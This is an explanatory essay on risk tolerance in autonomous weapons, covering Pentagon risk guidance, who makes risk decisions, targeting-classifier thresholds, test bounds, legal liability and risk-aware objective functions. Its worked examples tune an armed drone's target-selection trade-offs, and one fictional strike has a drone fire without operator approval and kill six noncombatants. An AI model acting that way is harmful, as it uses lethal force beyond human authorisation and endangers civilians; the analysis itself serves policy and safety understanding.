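# Risk tolerance in autonomous military systems: the decisions of developers, commanders and operators

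## What is risk tolerance, and who makes risk decisions about an autonomous system?

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a person or organisation will accept for a given purpose. For a weapon that can find and attack targets by itself, several people's tolerance matters, because no single person decides how the weapon will behave. Engineers make some of the decisions, sometimes years before a war starts. Officials and commanders make others when the weapon enters service and when it is sent on a mission, and an operator may have a few seconds to make the last one. These people may know little about one another's work, and they do not always mean the same thing by "risk".

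### Risk and the terms around it

Risk combines the probability of a bad outcome with its severity. A likely scratch on a car door is a smaller risk than an unlikely head-on collision. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, a voluntary guide for people who build, buy or use AI in the American armed forces, provides a method for scoring risk. Assessors first describe what would count as a minor, modest, major or extreme consequence. They then place the event in one of four probability bands, from "very unlikely" (roughly 0 to 20 percent) to "very likely" (roughly 81 to 100 percent), and read the score off a grid. In the guide's worked example, a likely event with extreme consequences scores 12.

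The grid is so crude that its lowest band includes both an event with a one-in-six chance and an event with a one-in-a-million chance. That difference matters greatly for a weapon that might fire on the wrong vehicle. Scores like these help people rank risks, but they are a poor guide to rare disasters.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all chosen safeguards are in place. In the same worked example, a safeguard reduces the event's likelihood from likely to very unlikely while the consequence stays extreme, so the score falls from 12 to a residual score of 4. Where one AI system depends on another, assessors can add a share of the supporting system's residual score to the dependent system's total.

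Someone has to set a risk threshold to determine whether a 4 is acceptable. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk or error above which an action is not allowed or needs higher approval. The guide leaves the number to the decision-maker. In one of its examples, every risk must score below 6, so the 4 passes and the 12 does not, and a system that fails goes to a higher authority. The same example requires zero risk of harm to people, which suits office software but is a condition no lethal weapon could meet.

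Unlike a threshold, which is explicit, risk tolerance may never be written down. It also changes with the purpose, so someone who rides a motorcycle to work every day may refuse to carry a child on it. In *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, the retired American general Jack Shanahan similarly suggests that armed forces might tolerate more risk in software that helps to plan attacks than in the weapons that carry them out.

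Risk attitude is how a decision-maker trades a higher average result against a chance of a bad one. Suppose an officer must send 20 trucks by one of two roads. On the first road, the convoy is certain to lose 2 trucks. On the second, it has a 90% chance of losing none and a 10% chance of losing all 20. The average loss is 2 trucks either way, so a risk-neutral officer has no preference. A risk-averse officer takes the first road, and might still take it if the certain loss rose to 3. A risk-seeking officer takes the second. Two officers could have the same risk tolerance, agreeing that the delivery is worth an average loss of at most 3 trucks, and still choose different roads because their risk attitudes differ.

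### A weapon that selects its own targets

The January 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, after someone has activated it, can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, as Noah Tan reported in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

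Tan's examples show how hard it is to tell the two categories apart. The Israeli Harpy drone, which since the early 1990s has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters, arguably counts as autonomous. The American company Anduril sells the Altius 600 and 700, drones that can recognise and track targets and coordinate in groups. The company has marketed them as supervised by an operator, but in 2023 its chief executive described a practice in which the operator makes the final decision on every target. The same drone could therefore fall into either category. Tan argues that the category depends on deployment policy as well as technical capacity, and that risk tolerance and the laws of armed conflict shape that policy.

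The directive also openly accepts some risk. It requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which its glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Unintended engagements are uses of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack. Designers do not have to achieve the lowest possible risk by building a weapon that never engages anything. The U.S. Department of Defense attached no figure to "acceptable", but it assigned the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

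A judgement about acceptable error has to be put in a form that software can use, such as an objective function, the formula that scores outcomes and that the system is built or trained to maximise. Suppose a delivery robot earns one point for each parcel and loses five for each collision with a pedestrian. If a few extra collisions let it deliver many more parcels, it scores higher with the collisions. If the penalty were 5,000 points, the highest-scoring robot would move slowly and deliver less. Whoever sets the penalty is making a risk decision, whether or not they think of it as one.

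In a hypothetical military example, an armed drone is sent to destroy 20 missile launchers in an area that also contains 980 other vehicles. It can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, where it identifies something else, such as a civilian lorry, as a target, and a miss, where it fails to identify a launcher, which then survives. If the drone identified nothing as a target, it would raise no false alarms but miss all 20 launchers, while if it identified every vehicle, it would miss none but raise 980 false alarms. Every usable design falls between these extremes, and someone has to decide where.

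### Who decides what

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, thinks the usual public focus on an autonomous weapon's operator and the moment of firing is far too narrow. Her three-part series in the journal *International Law Studies* traced decisions through a weapon's whole life, beginning with the design phase. Her summary in Just Security, *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, divides these decisions into three stages: design and development, command, and operation.

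Developers make the first risk decisions. They choose the machine-learning technique, collect and clean the training data, design the software and the operator's screen, and plan tests. Each choice can involve a risk decision. If the invented drone learned from too few pictures of civilian lorries, it may keep mistaking them for launchers, and a commander's later orders cannot correct that. The screen's design can also affect the operator's decisions. In an earlier Modern War Institute article, *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, Trabucco pointed out that an operator might respond differently to a 95 percent probability that a target is an enemy than to a 5 percent probability that it is not. The two figures describe the same risk, and a developer decides which one the operator sees.

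Before a unit receives the weapon, an official with acceptance authority formally agrees to field it. Acceptance authority is the right to accept a given level of residual risk on the organisation's behalf.

Commanders then decide whether to use the weapon and on what conditions. They can confine it to a marked area, certain categories of military target or a limited period. They also oversee the unit's training, updates to the system and the tests that follow those updates. For the drone, a commander might permit a two-hour search of one valley and forbid any attack near a town. Trabucco argues in her Just Security summary that such constraints can do more than a last-minute intervention. She also writes that commanders may have little knowledge of how the system will behave, because no test programme can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts. They therefore depend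 on others to tell them under which conditions the system is likely to fail.

In Trabucco's account, operators guide the system by authorising adjustments, observe what it does, and terminate an engagement that is going wrong. Fatigue, overload, the speed of the machine and a tendency to trust its suggestions all make operators a weaker safeguard, and Trabucco concludes that in some ways they have the least control of anyone. This conclusion rests on how such systems work, not on a measurement of whose choices alter the outcome most. It also fits some arrangements better than others, since an operator who must approve every target has much more control than one who watches a swarm and can only call it off.

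These three stages leave out the people who connect them. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) describes a group it calls integrators, who stand between developers and users and fit an AI system into an organisation's existing habits and equipment. They include project managers, human-factors experts, lawyers and systems engineers. Some developers hold the same job titles, and a few very experienced people belong to more than one group. Integrators, who go unnoticed when they do the job well, have to understand both sides, since developers often have little or no military training and senior officers seldom understand the deeper technical aspects of AI.

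Two examples suggest that users and integrators can affect a system's risks. In the Second World War, Japanese forces reused codewords, which helped American cryptographers uncover the plan to attack Midway. Better training might have prevented this reuse. Users of a 2003 American military planning tool kept asking for one simple way to enter a statement and avoided the tool's richer but more complicated method. An integrator who gives such users what they want has to decide which details to drop, and may drop a warning about uncertainty.

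Müller and colleagues wrote about AI that advises governments on whether to go to war, so their argument should be applied to weapons with care. Few people use such a system, and nobody can find out what would have happened if the government had decided otherwise. A drone is easier to check, because a trial on a test range can show whether it found the launcher. But a drone also needs an integrator, someone who explains to its commander what a confidence score means and tells the developers that the unit expects to fly in dust or snow. The article warns that integrators who rank below the users can be overruled or dismissed, and may learn to keep quiet about problems. That warning may apply even more strongly inside a chain of command.

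### Risk of what?

Developers, commanders and operators can all promise to keep risk low but mean different harms. Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, distinguishes two kinds of risk that commanders weigh before deploying a system. "Risk to mission" concerns how much the weapon would help the mission succeed, or its absence would compromise it, including the human, material and financial costs. "Risk to force" concerns whether using or not using the weapon makes harm to one's own and allied personnel more likely. Both definitions include the risk of not using a weapon, which a developer who looks only at the machine's errors could easily overlook. Harm to civilians is another kind of risk, which Shanahan lists among the things weapon developers aim to minimise.

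Reducing one of these risks can increase another. Suppose the drone's commander shrinks the search area to keep the drone away from a town. Civilians there are safer, but any launcher outside the new boundary survives and may fire on the commander's own troops. If the commander instead requires an operator to confirm each target, false alarms may fall, provided the operator can tell a launcher from a lorry on the screen. But confirmation delays the strike, and a launcher can drive off in the meantime.

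Delay can endanger civilians too. The Modern War Institute article opens with a fictional strike in which a drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle on a remote road, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests the operator's permission to attack. The operator is still thinking when, with one second left, the drone fires without an answer. Six noncombatants die. Taking longer to decide gave the operator a better chance of noticing bystanders but let the vehicle get closer to people's homes. The planner who had authorised strikes in remote areas had also made a risk decision, as had whoever built or configured the drone to fire without an answer.

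Better accuracy does not remove the risk of escalation, which is the chance that an attack widens the conflict or makes it more violent. The drone might destroy all 20 launchers without hitting another vehicle and still provoke a far larger reply if the enemy government considered those launchers essential to its survival. Whoever decides that the launchers are worth attacking is therefore responsible for this risk, rather than the engineer who reduces the drone's error rate.

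A commander also may not trade one kind of risk for another without limit. The U.S. Department of Defense's definition of an unintended engagement includes unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Commanders can set stricter limits on civilian harm than the law requires, but their own tolerance for such harm does not loosen the legal limits.

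## How do developers decide how much error is acceptable?

Developers have to decide how often the weapon may be wrong long before a commander weighs these harms against one another. Much of that decision consists of setting one number in a classifier, a program that sorts what a sensor detects into categories such as "launcher" and "other vehicle".

### From a score to a decision

The hypothetical drone's classifier gives each vehicle a score between 0 and 1, which should represent the probability that the vehicle is a missile launcher. Developers set a decision threshold, and the drone identifies every vehicle that scores at or above it as a target. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) describes this threshold as an adjustable setting that controls the trade-off between false alarms and misses.

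The trade-off exists because the scores overlap. A lorry carrying a long pipe might score 0.8, while a launcher under camouflage netting scores 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the drone finds the launcher but also raises a false alarm on the lorry. Raising the threshold to 0.9 prevents the false alarm but makes the drone miss the launcher, and no other threshold classifies both vehicles correctly. Developers can reduce both errors only by improving the classifier or its sensors, because moving the threshold reduces one error by increasing the other.

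Suppose the drone's developers are considering two settings. The looser setting detects 90 percent of launchers and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of other vehicles. Among 20 launchers and 980 other vehicles, the drone would detect 18 launchers and raise about 10 false alarms. The stricter setting detects 70 percent of launchers and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of other vehicles, so the drone would detect 14 launchers and raise about 1 false alarm. The stricter setting spares about nine vehicles and the people in them, but leaves four more launchers able to fire.

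The looser setting has a false-alarm rate of only 1 percent. But other vehicles outnumber launchers by 49 to 1, so more than a third of the vehicles the drone identifies as targets (10 out of 28) are not launchers.

### Putting a price on each error

One way to choose a threshold is to compare the costs of the two errors. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm, C_M the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a vehicle is a launcher. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the drone attacks, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × C_M. Attacking is therefore the cheaper choice when

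(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_M

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M).

The threshold for acting depends only on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. If the two are equally bad, the drone should act when the probability is above 0.50. If a false alarm is 10 times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.91, and if it is 100 times as bad, to 0.99.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this rule and points out that acting on something improbable can be right. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Suppose the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, loses the full amount by approving a fraudulent one, and earns 2 percent by approving a legitimate one. It should then refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds about 15 percent,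 but a $1,000 payment if it exceeds only about 4 percent. The right threshold depends on the stakes in each case, but a drone with one fixed threshold applies the same standard on an empty road as outside a hospital, where a false alarm could do far more harm.

The following table applies three cost ratios to the drone's two settings and to a drone that never attacks. One miss costs 1 unit.

| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Total cost at 1:1 | Total cost at 10:1 | Total cost at 100:1 |
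|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2 | 10 | 12 | 102 | 1,002 |
| Stricter | 6 | 1 | 7 | 16 | 106 |
| Never attack | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The stricter setting is the better of the two unless letting a launcher escape is more than about twice as bad as hitting a civilian lorry. But neither setting is good enough for anyone who thinks hitting the lorry is 100 times worse than letting the launcher escape. They should demand a still higher threshold or leave the drone on the ground.

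The rule also depends on two conditions that Flores and colleagues state. The scores must be calibrated, so that 90 percent of vehicles scoring 0.9 are launchers, and targets must be as common in the field as they were in training. Developers often break the second condition deliberately, because a classifier learns little about launchers from data that contain hardly any. Suppose they trained the drone on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles. A score of 0.91 then means odds of 10 to 1 that the vehicle is a launcher. In the search area, other vehicles outnumber launchers 49 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of only 10 to 49, or a probability of about 17 percent. Elkan proved a formula for this correction. Without it, a drone with an apparently cautious threshold of 0.91 could attack vehicles that are probably not launchers.

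### What a test can show

To find out whether the stricter setting really has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, developers can show the classifier a series of vehicles that are not launchers. Suppose it gets all of them right. If the true false-alarm rate is r, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − r)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n.

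The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Developers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a false alarm to show that the false alarm rate is no more than 0.1 percent. If one false alarm occurs, they need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

Even that rate may be too high for a weapon that examines many vehicles. If a drone has 980 chances to raise a false alarm on each mission and its errors are independent, a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate gives it a 62 percent chance of raising at least one. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require a rate of about 1 in 100,000, and demonstrating that rate would take nearly 300,000 trials without a failure.

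The trials also have to be independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three thousand photographs of the same 30 lorries in the same desert provide much less evidence than photographs of 3,000 different lorries. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo's legal study of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, mentions smoke, camouflage and concealment as conditions that make accurate data hard to collect. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, adds surroundings that change after launch and civilian objects that resemble targets. It also warns that in complex systems whose parts closely affect one another, small faults can combine in ways the designers did not foresee. Testing the camera and the classifier separately would not reveal such a combination.

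An enemy that adapts weakens the bound further. The calculation treats each vehicle as a random draw from a fixed population, but an enemy can choose what the drone sees. Soldiers who discover that it overlooks launchers under a certain kind of tarpaulin will cover all their launchers that way. They could also make civilian lorries look like launchers to draw its fire. Either trick could make the field error rate many times higher than the test rate. More trials of the same kind would not help, but developers can have a team play the enemy and look for such weaknesses before the real enemy does.

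Some evidence suggests that the gap between tests and use matters in practice. The German research institute GIGA (2026) states that autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in complex urban surroundings. A launcher in open country is easier to recognise than a combatant in a city, so good test results with launchers are weak evidence that a system will recognise combatants.

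American military guidance leaves developers to decide how much error is acceptable. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's toolkit for responsible AI (RAI), lists questions about how a team will measure error rates, whether those rates stay consistent in unusual cases, and how the team has tested them in real-world settings. A team could answer every question and still have to decide for itself whether an error rate of, for example, 0.1 percent was low enough.

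### Less visible choices

Developers can also set a threshold without noticing. Scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, turns probabilities into labels with a default cut-off of 0.5, according to its documentation, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*. A developer who leaves the default in place in effect treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) defends a threshold of one half only when the two errors are equally bad and the prediction model is correctly specified. Medical panels generally recommend other thresholds when one error is worse than the other. For example, their advice on colorectal cancer screening implies a higher threshold for people aged 76 to 85 than for those aged 50 to 75.

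Accuracy, the usual measure of success, contains the same assumption. It is the share of all answers that are correct, so it counts every error equally. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences. It can be badly misleading when targets are rare. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) explains this with the example of a cancer test that calls every patient healthy. The invented drone would be 98 percent accurate if it never identified a launcher. At the looser setting, where it finds 18 launchers, its accuracy rises only to 98.8 percent.

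Changing the training data can also move the threshold. Elkan proved that multiplying the number of non-targets in the training data by ten can make a program with a built-in threshold of 0.5 behave as if the threshold were 0.91. Someone who adds or deletes pictures of lorries to balance a data set may therefore change how readily the drone attacks. Elkan found that this method had little effect on some standard kinds of classifier, and recommended training on the data as they are, then setting the threshold explicitly according to how bad each kind of error is. This also helps officials review a weapon, because they can read a threshold in a document more easily than infer it from a million pictures.

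Someone also has to label the photographs from which the classifier learns, deciding, for example, whether a long vehicle half hidden by trees is a launcher. An instruction to label doubtful cases as launchers would teach the drone to attack more readily. The test set may use the same labels, in which case the drone's mistakes would count as correct answers and the measured error rate would be lower than the true rate.

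Finally, developers choose what the operator's screen shows. If it displays a red box around each vehicle above the threshold, a lorry that barely qualified looks the same as an unmistakable launcher. Vehicles just below the threshold do not appear, so the operator cannot correct a miss. Trabucco warns in Just Security that interfaces that hide uncertainty or limit an operator's power to override the machine can make intervention "more symbolic than substantive". But a screen that displayed a score for all 1,000 vehicles could overload the operator.

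### Is the threshold a value judgement?

Developers can use tests to find out how often the drone mistakes a lorry for a launcher, but not to decide how many surviving launchers are as bad as one dead lorry driver. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence "inductive risk", and they disagree about whether weighing it is part of a scientist's job.

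Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgements when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner located the value judgement partly in the choice of a confidence level. Developers must make that choice when they test the drone's false-alarm rate, because statistics alone cannot determine the right level. If they wanted 99 percent confidence instead of 95, they would need about 4,600 trials without a failure instead of 3,000.

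The philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000. As Karaca recounts, she held that scientists run the same kind of risk when they accept data, methods and interpretations, not only when they accept a final conclusion. Discarding blurred photographs from a test, for example, could hide the conditions in which the drone attacks the wrong vehicle. Karaca applied the argument to classifiers. Developers can weight the two errors by seriousness during training, and different weights produce different classifiers from the same data. The data do not determine which weights are right, so Karaca concluded that developers have to make a social value judgement.

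Jeffrey (1956) rejected this picture of science in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, arguing that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to the people who will act on them. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine is probably, but not certainly, free of live virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. A scientist who declared the batch safe or unsafe would serve one of them badly. If the scientist reports the probability instead, each can apply their own standard.

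This division of labour works reasonably well for a drone that only advises. The developers supply a score of 0.93, and an officer who knows what is nearby decides whether to attack. With an autonomous weapon, no officer makes that decision. Jeffrey observed that someone who bets on whether ice is thick enough can adjust the stake to the odds, but a skater who tries the ice "cannot arrange to fall in only part way". A drone likewise either attacks a vehicle or doesn't, so someone has to decide before it takes off how it should act on a given probability.

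That person does not have to be a developer. Jeffrey allowed that a scientist could make a separate decision for each use, and developers could likewise leave the threshold for a commander to set before each mission. Elkan's advice to estimate probabilities first and apply costs later shows that this is technically possible. It also weakens Karaca's conclusion, since developers can build costs into the training but do not always have to. If they do not know what ratio a commander will choose, they can use Flores and colleagues' method to compare classifiers over a range of plausible thresholds. For ratios between 10:1 and 100:1, they would compare the candidates at thresholds between 0.91 and 0.99, since the best classifier at 0.5 may not be the best in that range.

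Jeffrey's reply still does not free developers from value judgements. Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability as 0.93 means accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.93. Jeffrey responded that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but admitted that the objection was among the weightiest against his view. A developer of an autonomous weapon cannot give the same response, because the drone will compare 0.93 with its threshold as though the figure were correct. Whoever releases the software has therefore accepted that the figure is accurate enough to use in deciding whether to kill. Karaca does grant Jeffrey that counting correct test answers requires no social values, although deciding whether the count is good enough for a particular use does require them.

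### Programmers' legal control over a weapon's effects

Bo argues that if a drone hits a civilian lorry, the distance in time and space between writing its software and causing a death should not rule out the programmer's criminal responsibility. Public debate tends to look first to the user of an autonomous machine, as it did after the 2018 Uber crash.

Bo proposes two tests in addition to showing that the death would not have happened without the programmer's work, because the same is true of the work of countless other people. The programmer must have been able to understand and foresee the risk, and the risk must fall within the programmer's "functional obligations", the duties of the job. A classifier that misidentifies vehicles because of poor algorithm design could meet both tests, as could a failure to protect the drone against a foreseeable kind of hacking. Some programmers also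 update target settings shortly before or during an operation, which may let them foresee the risks of a specific attack.

In Bo's account, programmers usually cannot control other causes, such as other people's labelling mistakes, failed communications, and changes in enemy tactics that nobody could easily foresee. Bo adds that designing the operator's interface is arguably not a programmer's duty, at least for self-driving cars. Bo uses "programmer" narrowly, for someone who writes instructions for computers, and acknowledges that many other people help to build these systems. Someone else may therefore be responsible for a label or screen layout that contributed to a death, but that person could be difficult to identify.

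A programmer's criminal liability also depends on their state of mind. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial risk, while a negligent person is unaware of a risk they should have noticed. According to Bo, negligent programming cannot make someone guilty of a war crime. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the war crime of indiscriminate attack, but lawyers still dispute whether it is enough under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court.

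This distinction gives developers an incentive not to look for errors. If they run thousands of trials and discover that the drone often mistakes fuel tankers for launchers, they know about the risk and could be reckless if they ignore it, whereas if they never test it on tankers, they may be merely negligent. Bo expects that programmers may eventually know enough about the reliability of their data to have a duty to check it, but assumes that they do not yet. Until they do, the pressure to look for such errors has to come mainly from customers' test requirements and the legal review of new weapons, rather than the threat of prosecution.

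## How does a tolerance for risk get into an objective function?

The cost rule for setting a classifier's threshold minimises the average cost of errors, so it is risk-neutral, like the officer who had no preference between two roads with the same average loss of trucks. The objective function will include a more cautious attitude only if someone writes it in.

Suppose planners score two ways of flying the drone's mission. Option A, a narrow search, always earns 5 points. Option B, a wide search, earns 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 20 with probability 0.1, because the drone may attack a civilian convoy unlike anything in its training data. B's average score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so a system that maximises the average score chooses B.

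Using the average is a choice about risk. Any AI system that makes decisions under uncertainty reflects a risk attitude "one way or the other", as Paté-Cornell (2025) puts it in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*. Developers who never discuss risk attitudes usually build a risk-neutral system.

### Changing the value of each point

One way to make a system more cautious is to change how much each point is worth. A utility function U(x) converts a score x into a value, and expected utility is the average of those values, weighted by probability:

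EU = p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + …

If U is a straight line, the system is risk-neutral. If U flattens as the score rises, each extra point is worth less than the one before, so losing 10 points does more harm than gaining 10 does good. The risk-aversion coefficient measures this curvature:

−U″(x) / U′(x)

U′ is the slope of the curve and U″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing U″ by U′ removes the arbitrary units of utility. For the function U(x) = −exp(−ax), the coefficient equals a at every score, so developers can set the risk attitude with a single number.

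With this function, A has a utility of −exp(−5a) and B has an expected utility of −0.9 exp(−10a) − 0.1 exp(20a). The two are equal at about a = 0.037. The table shows, for several values of a, the certain score that the system would accept in place of B.

| Risk aversion a | Certain score as good as B | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 7.0 | B |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | B |
| 0.037 | 5.0 | Either |
| 0.1 | −0.7 | A |

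At a = 0.1, the system chooses a small certain loss over option B, even though B succeeds nine times out of ten.

The right value of a depends on the scale of the scores. If a developer multiplies every score by 10, the system switches from B to A when a reaches 0.0037 instead of 0.037. Engineers often rescale rewards to make training more stable. If they did so here and left a at 0.01, the system would switch from B to A even though nobody had decided to make it more cautious.

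Curvature also cannot reproduce every preference. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a well-known case from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Choosing the gamble over the certain $1 million means exchanging an 11 percent chance of $1 million for a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Choosing the 10 percent chance of $5 million over the 11 percent chance of $1 million means making the same exchange. Any utility function that favours the exchange in one choice must favour it in the other, so no curve fits both preferences. Developers who want a machine to give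 certainty this extra weight need a different method.

### Looking at the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score across a chosen share of outcomes, counting from the worst. The share determines how cautious the system is. At 10 percent, A scores 5 and B scores −20, so A ranks higher. At 60 percent, B's score rises to 5 and the options tie. At 100 percent, CVaR is the average of all outcomes, and B ranks higher, with 7 to A's 5.

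Developers can also combine CVaR with the ordinary average. A and B tie if the worst tenth gets 7.4 percent of the weight and the average gets the rest. Such a small weight is enough to produce a tie because the bad outcome is so far below the others.

A chance constraint instead caps the probability of a bad outcome. If the planners cap the chance of loss at 5 percent, they must reject B. If they cap it at 10 percent, a system that maximises the average within the cap will choose B, because B has the higher average. B's estimated chance of loss is exactly 10 percent, so the decision depends on how accurate that estimate is. If B caused a loss in 20 of 200 simulated missions, the true figure could plausibly be from about 6 to 15 percent.

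The cap also ignores the size of the loss. It treats a 10 percent chance of losing 20 points the same as a 10 percent chance of losing 20,000 points. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, therefore consider chance constraints suitable for events that either happen or do not, such as hitting an obstacle, but not for harms that vary in size. An attack on a civilian vehicle either happens or does not, but its harm also varies in size, because the vehicle may carry one person or fifty.

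Value at risk, the lowest level that costs exceed with no more than a chosen probability, has the same weakness. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, one robot has a 20 percent chance of a cost of 3, and another has a 20 percent chance of a cost of 10 billion. Value at risk at the 30 percent level leaves out both outcomes and gives the second robot the better score, because its next-worst cost is 1.99 and the first robot's is 2. CVaR gives the first robot the better score. In 2014 international banking regulators replaced value at risk with CVaR in their guidelines for market risk.

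The other extreme, judging each plan only by its worst possible outcome, would also favour A. But it would rule out almost any real mission, since every flight has some chance of disaster. Majumdar and Pavone observe that a self-driving car designed only to avoid crashing would stay in the garage.

### Penalties and hard constraints

Many developers subtract a penalty from the score, such as λ times the chance of loss. A still scores 5, while B scores 7 − 0.1λ, so the choice switches from B to A when λ rises above 20. Setting λ to 20 has the same effect as counting B's bad outcome as −40 instead of −20.

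A large enough gain can outweigh a penalty. At λ = 30, the system chooses A, which scores 5 to B's 4. But if success with B is worth 20 points instead of 10, B's penalised score rises to 13 and the system chooses B again, even though its chance of attacking the convoy is still 10 percent. A hard constraint, such as a 5 percent cap on that chance, rules out B however much success is worth.

This makes hard constraints attractive for harms that no military gain can justify. But a 5 percent cap rules out a 5.1 percent risk while putting no penalty on a 4.9 percent risk. Every option may also break the cap, for example because an enemy is already firing at the system. Developers have to specify what the system should do in that case, which is another decision about risk.

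Constrained reinforcement learning combines a limit with a penalty. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The constrained version also measures a cost, such as how often a mission ends in a loss, and keeps it below a limit d. If R is the average reward and C the average cost, the software maximises

R − λ(C − d)

while the training algorithm adjusts λ. When the cost is above the limit, λ rises. When it is below, λ falls, but never below zero. The multiplier λ acts as a price on risk, and the algorithm looks for the lowest price that keeps the software within the limit.

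Suppose developers train the drone's software on options A and B with a 5 percent limit on the chance of loss. At first λ is 0, so the software chooses B, which has a 10 percent chance of loss. This exceeds the limit, so the algorithm raises λ. Once λ passes 20, A scores higher and the software switches to it. The chance of loss falls to zero, and the algorithm lowers λ again. With suitable averaging, training settles at λ = 20 and the software chooses B half the time, with an average score of 6 and a 5 percent chance of loss.

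The final value of λ is useful to whoever set the limit. If λ is 20, loosening the limit from 5 to 6 percent would raise the average score by 0.2 points. An official could decide whether that gain was worth losing one more mission in every hundred, which is easier than guessing a suitable penalty in advance.

But the software meets the 5 percent limit only on average. It takes no risk on half its missions and a 10 percent risk on the other half, so a commander would be mistaken to think that the limit applied to each mission. If developers want it to apply to each mission, they have to require that explicitly, and the drone must then always choose A. The software also breaks the limit repeatedly during training to find the right penalty for risk, so developers train it in a simulator.

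### What should a sensible measure of risk do?

Majumdar and Pavone proposed rules for choosing among the many available methods. They imagined a government agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the harm the robot might do. The size of the deposit is the agency's measure of risk. They argued that this measure should satisfy six axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
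| Monotonicity | A robot that never costs more than another, whatever happens, needs no larger a deposit |
| Translation invariance | Adding a certain cost of 3 raises the deposit by 3 |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits |
| Comonotone additivity | If two robots' costs always rise and fall together, their joint deposit equals that sum |
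| Law invariance | Two tasks with the same costs at the same probabilities need the same deposit |

Only the average, the worst case, CVaR and weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels satisfy all six. The popular method of adding a multiple of the variance to the average cost satisfies only the last. In one of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and a second has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same circumstances. The first is never worse and sometimes better, but its costs are more spread out. Its average plus variance is therefore 3.75, against about 3.44 for the second, so a robot minimizing this measure would choose the second.

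The two axioms about pairs of robots matter for groups of drones. Subadditivity allows a smaller deposit because a second drone can make up for the first one's failure. But if both drones run the same classifier and the same kind of tarpaulin fools both, the second provides no such protection. Developers who assume the failures are independent will underestimate the risk of a large swarm.

Positive homogeneity is harder to defend for armed forces. Majumdar and Pavone justify it as a change of units, like converting dollars to cents. But losing all 20 of a unit's drones may be much more than ten times as bad as losing 2, because the unit can no longer do its job. The exponential utility function can express that, which is why it breaks this axiom. Majumdar and Pavone leave open whether every application needs all six axioms, though their doubts concern the two axioms about pairs.

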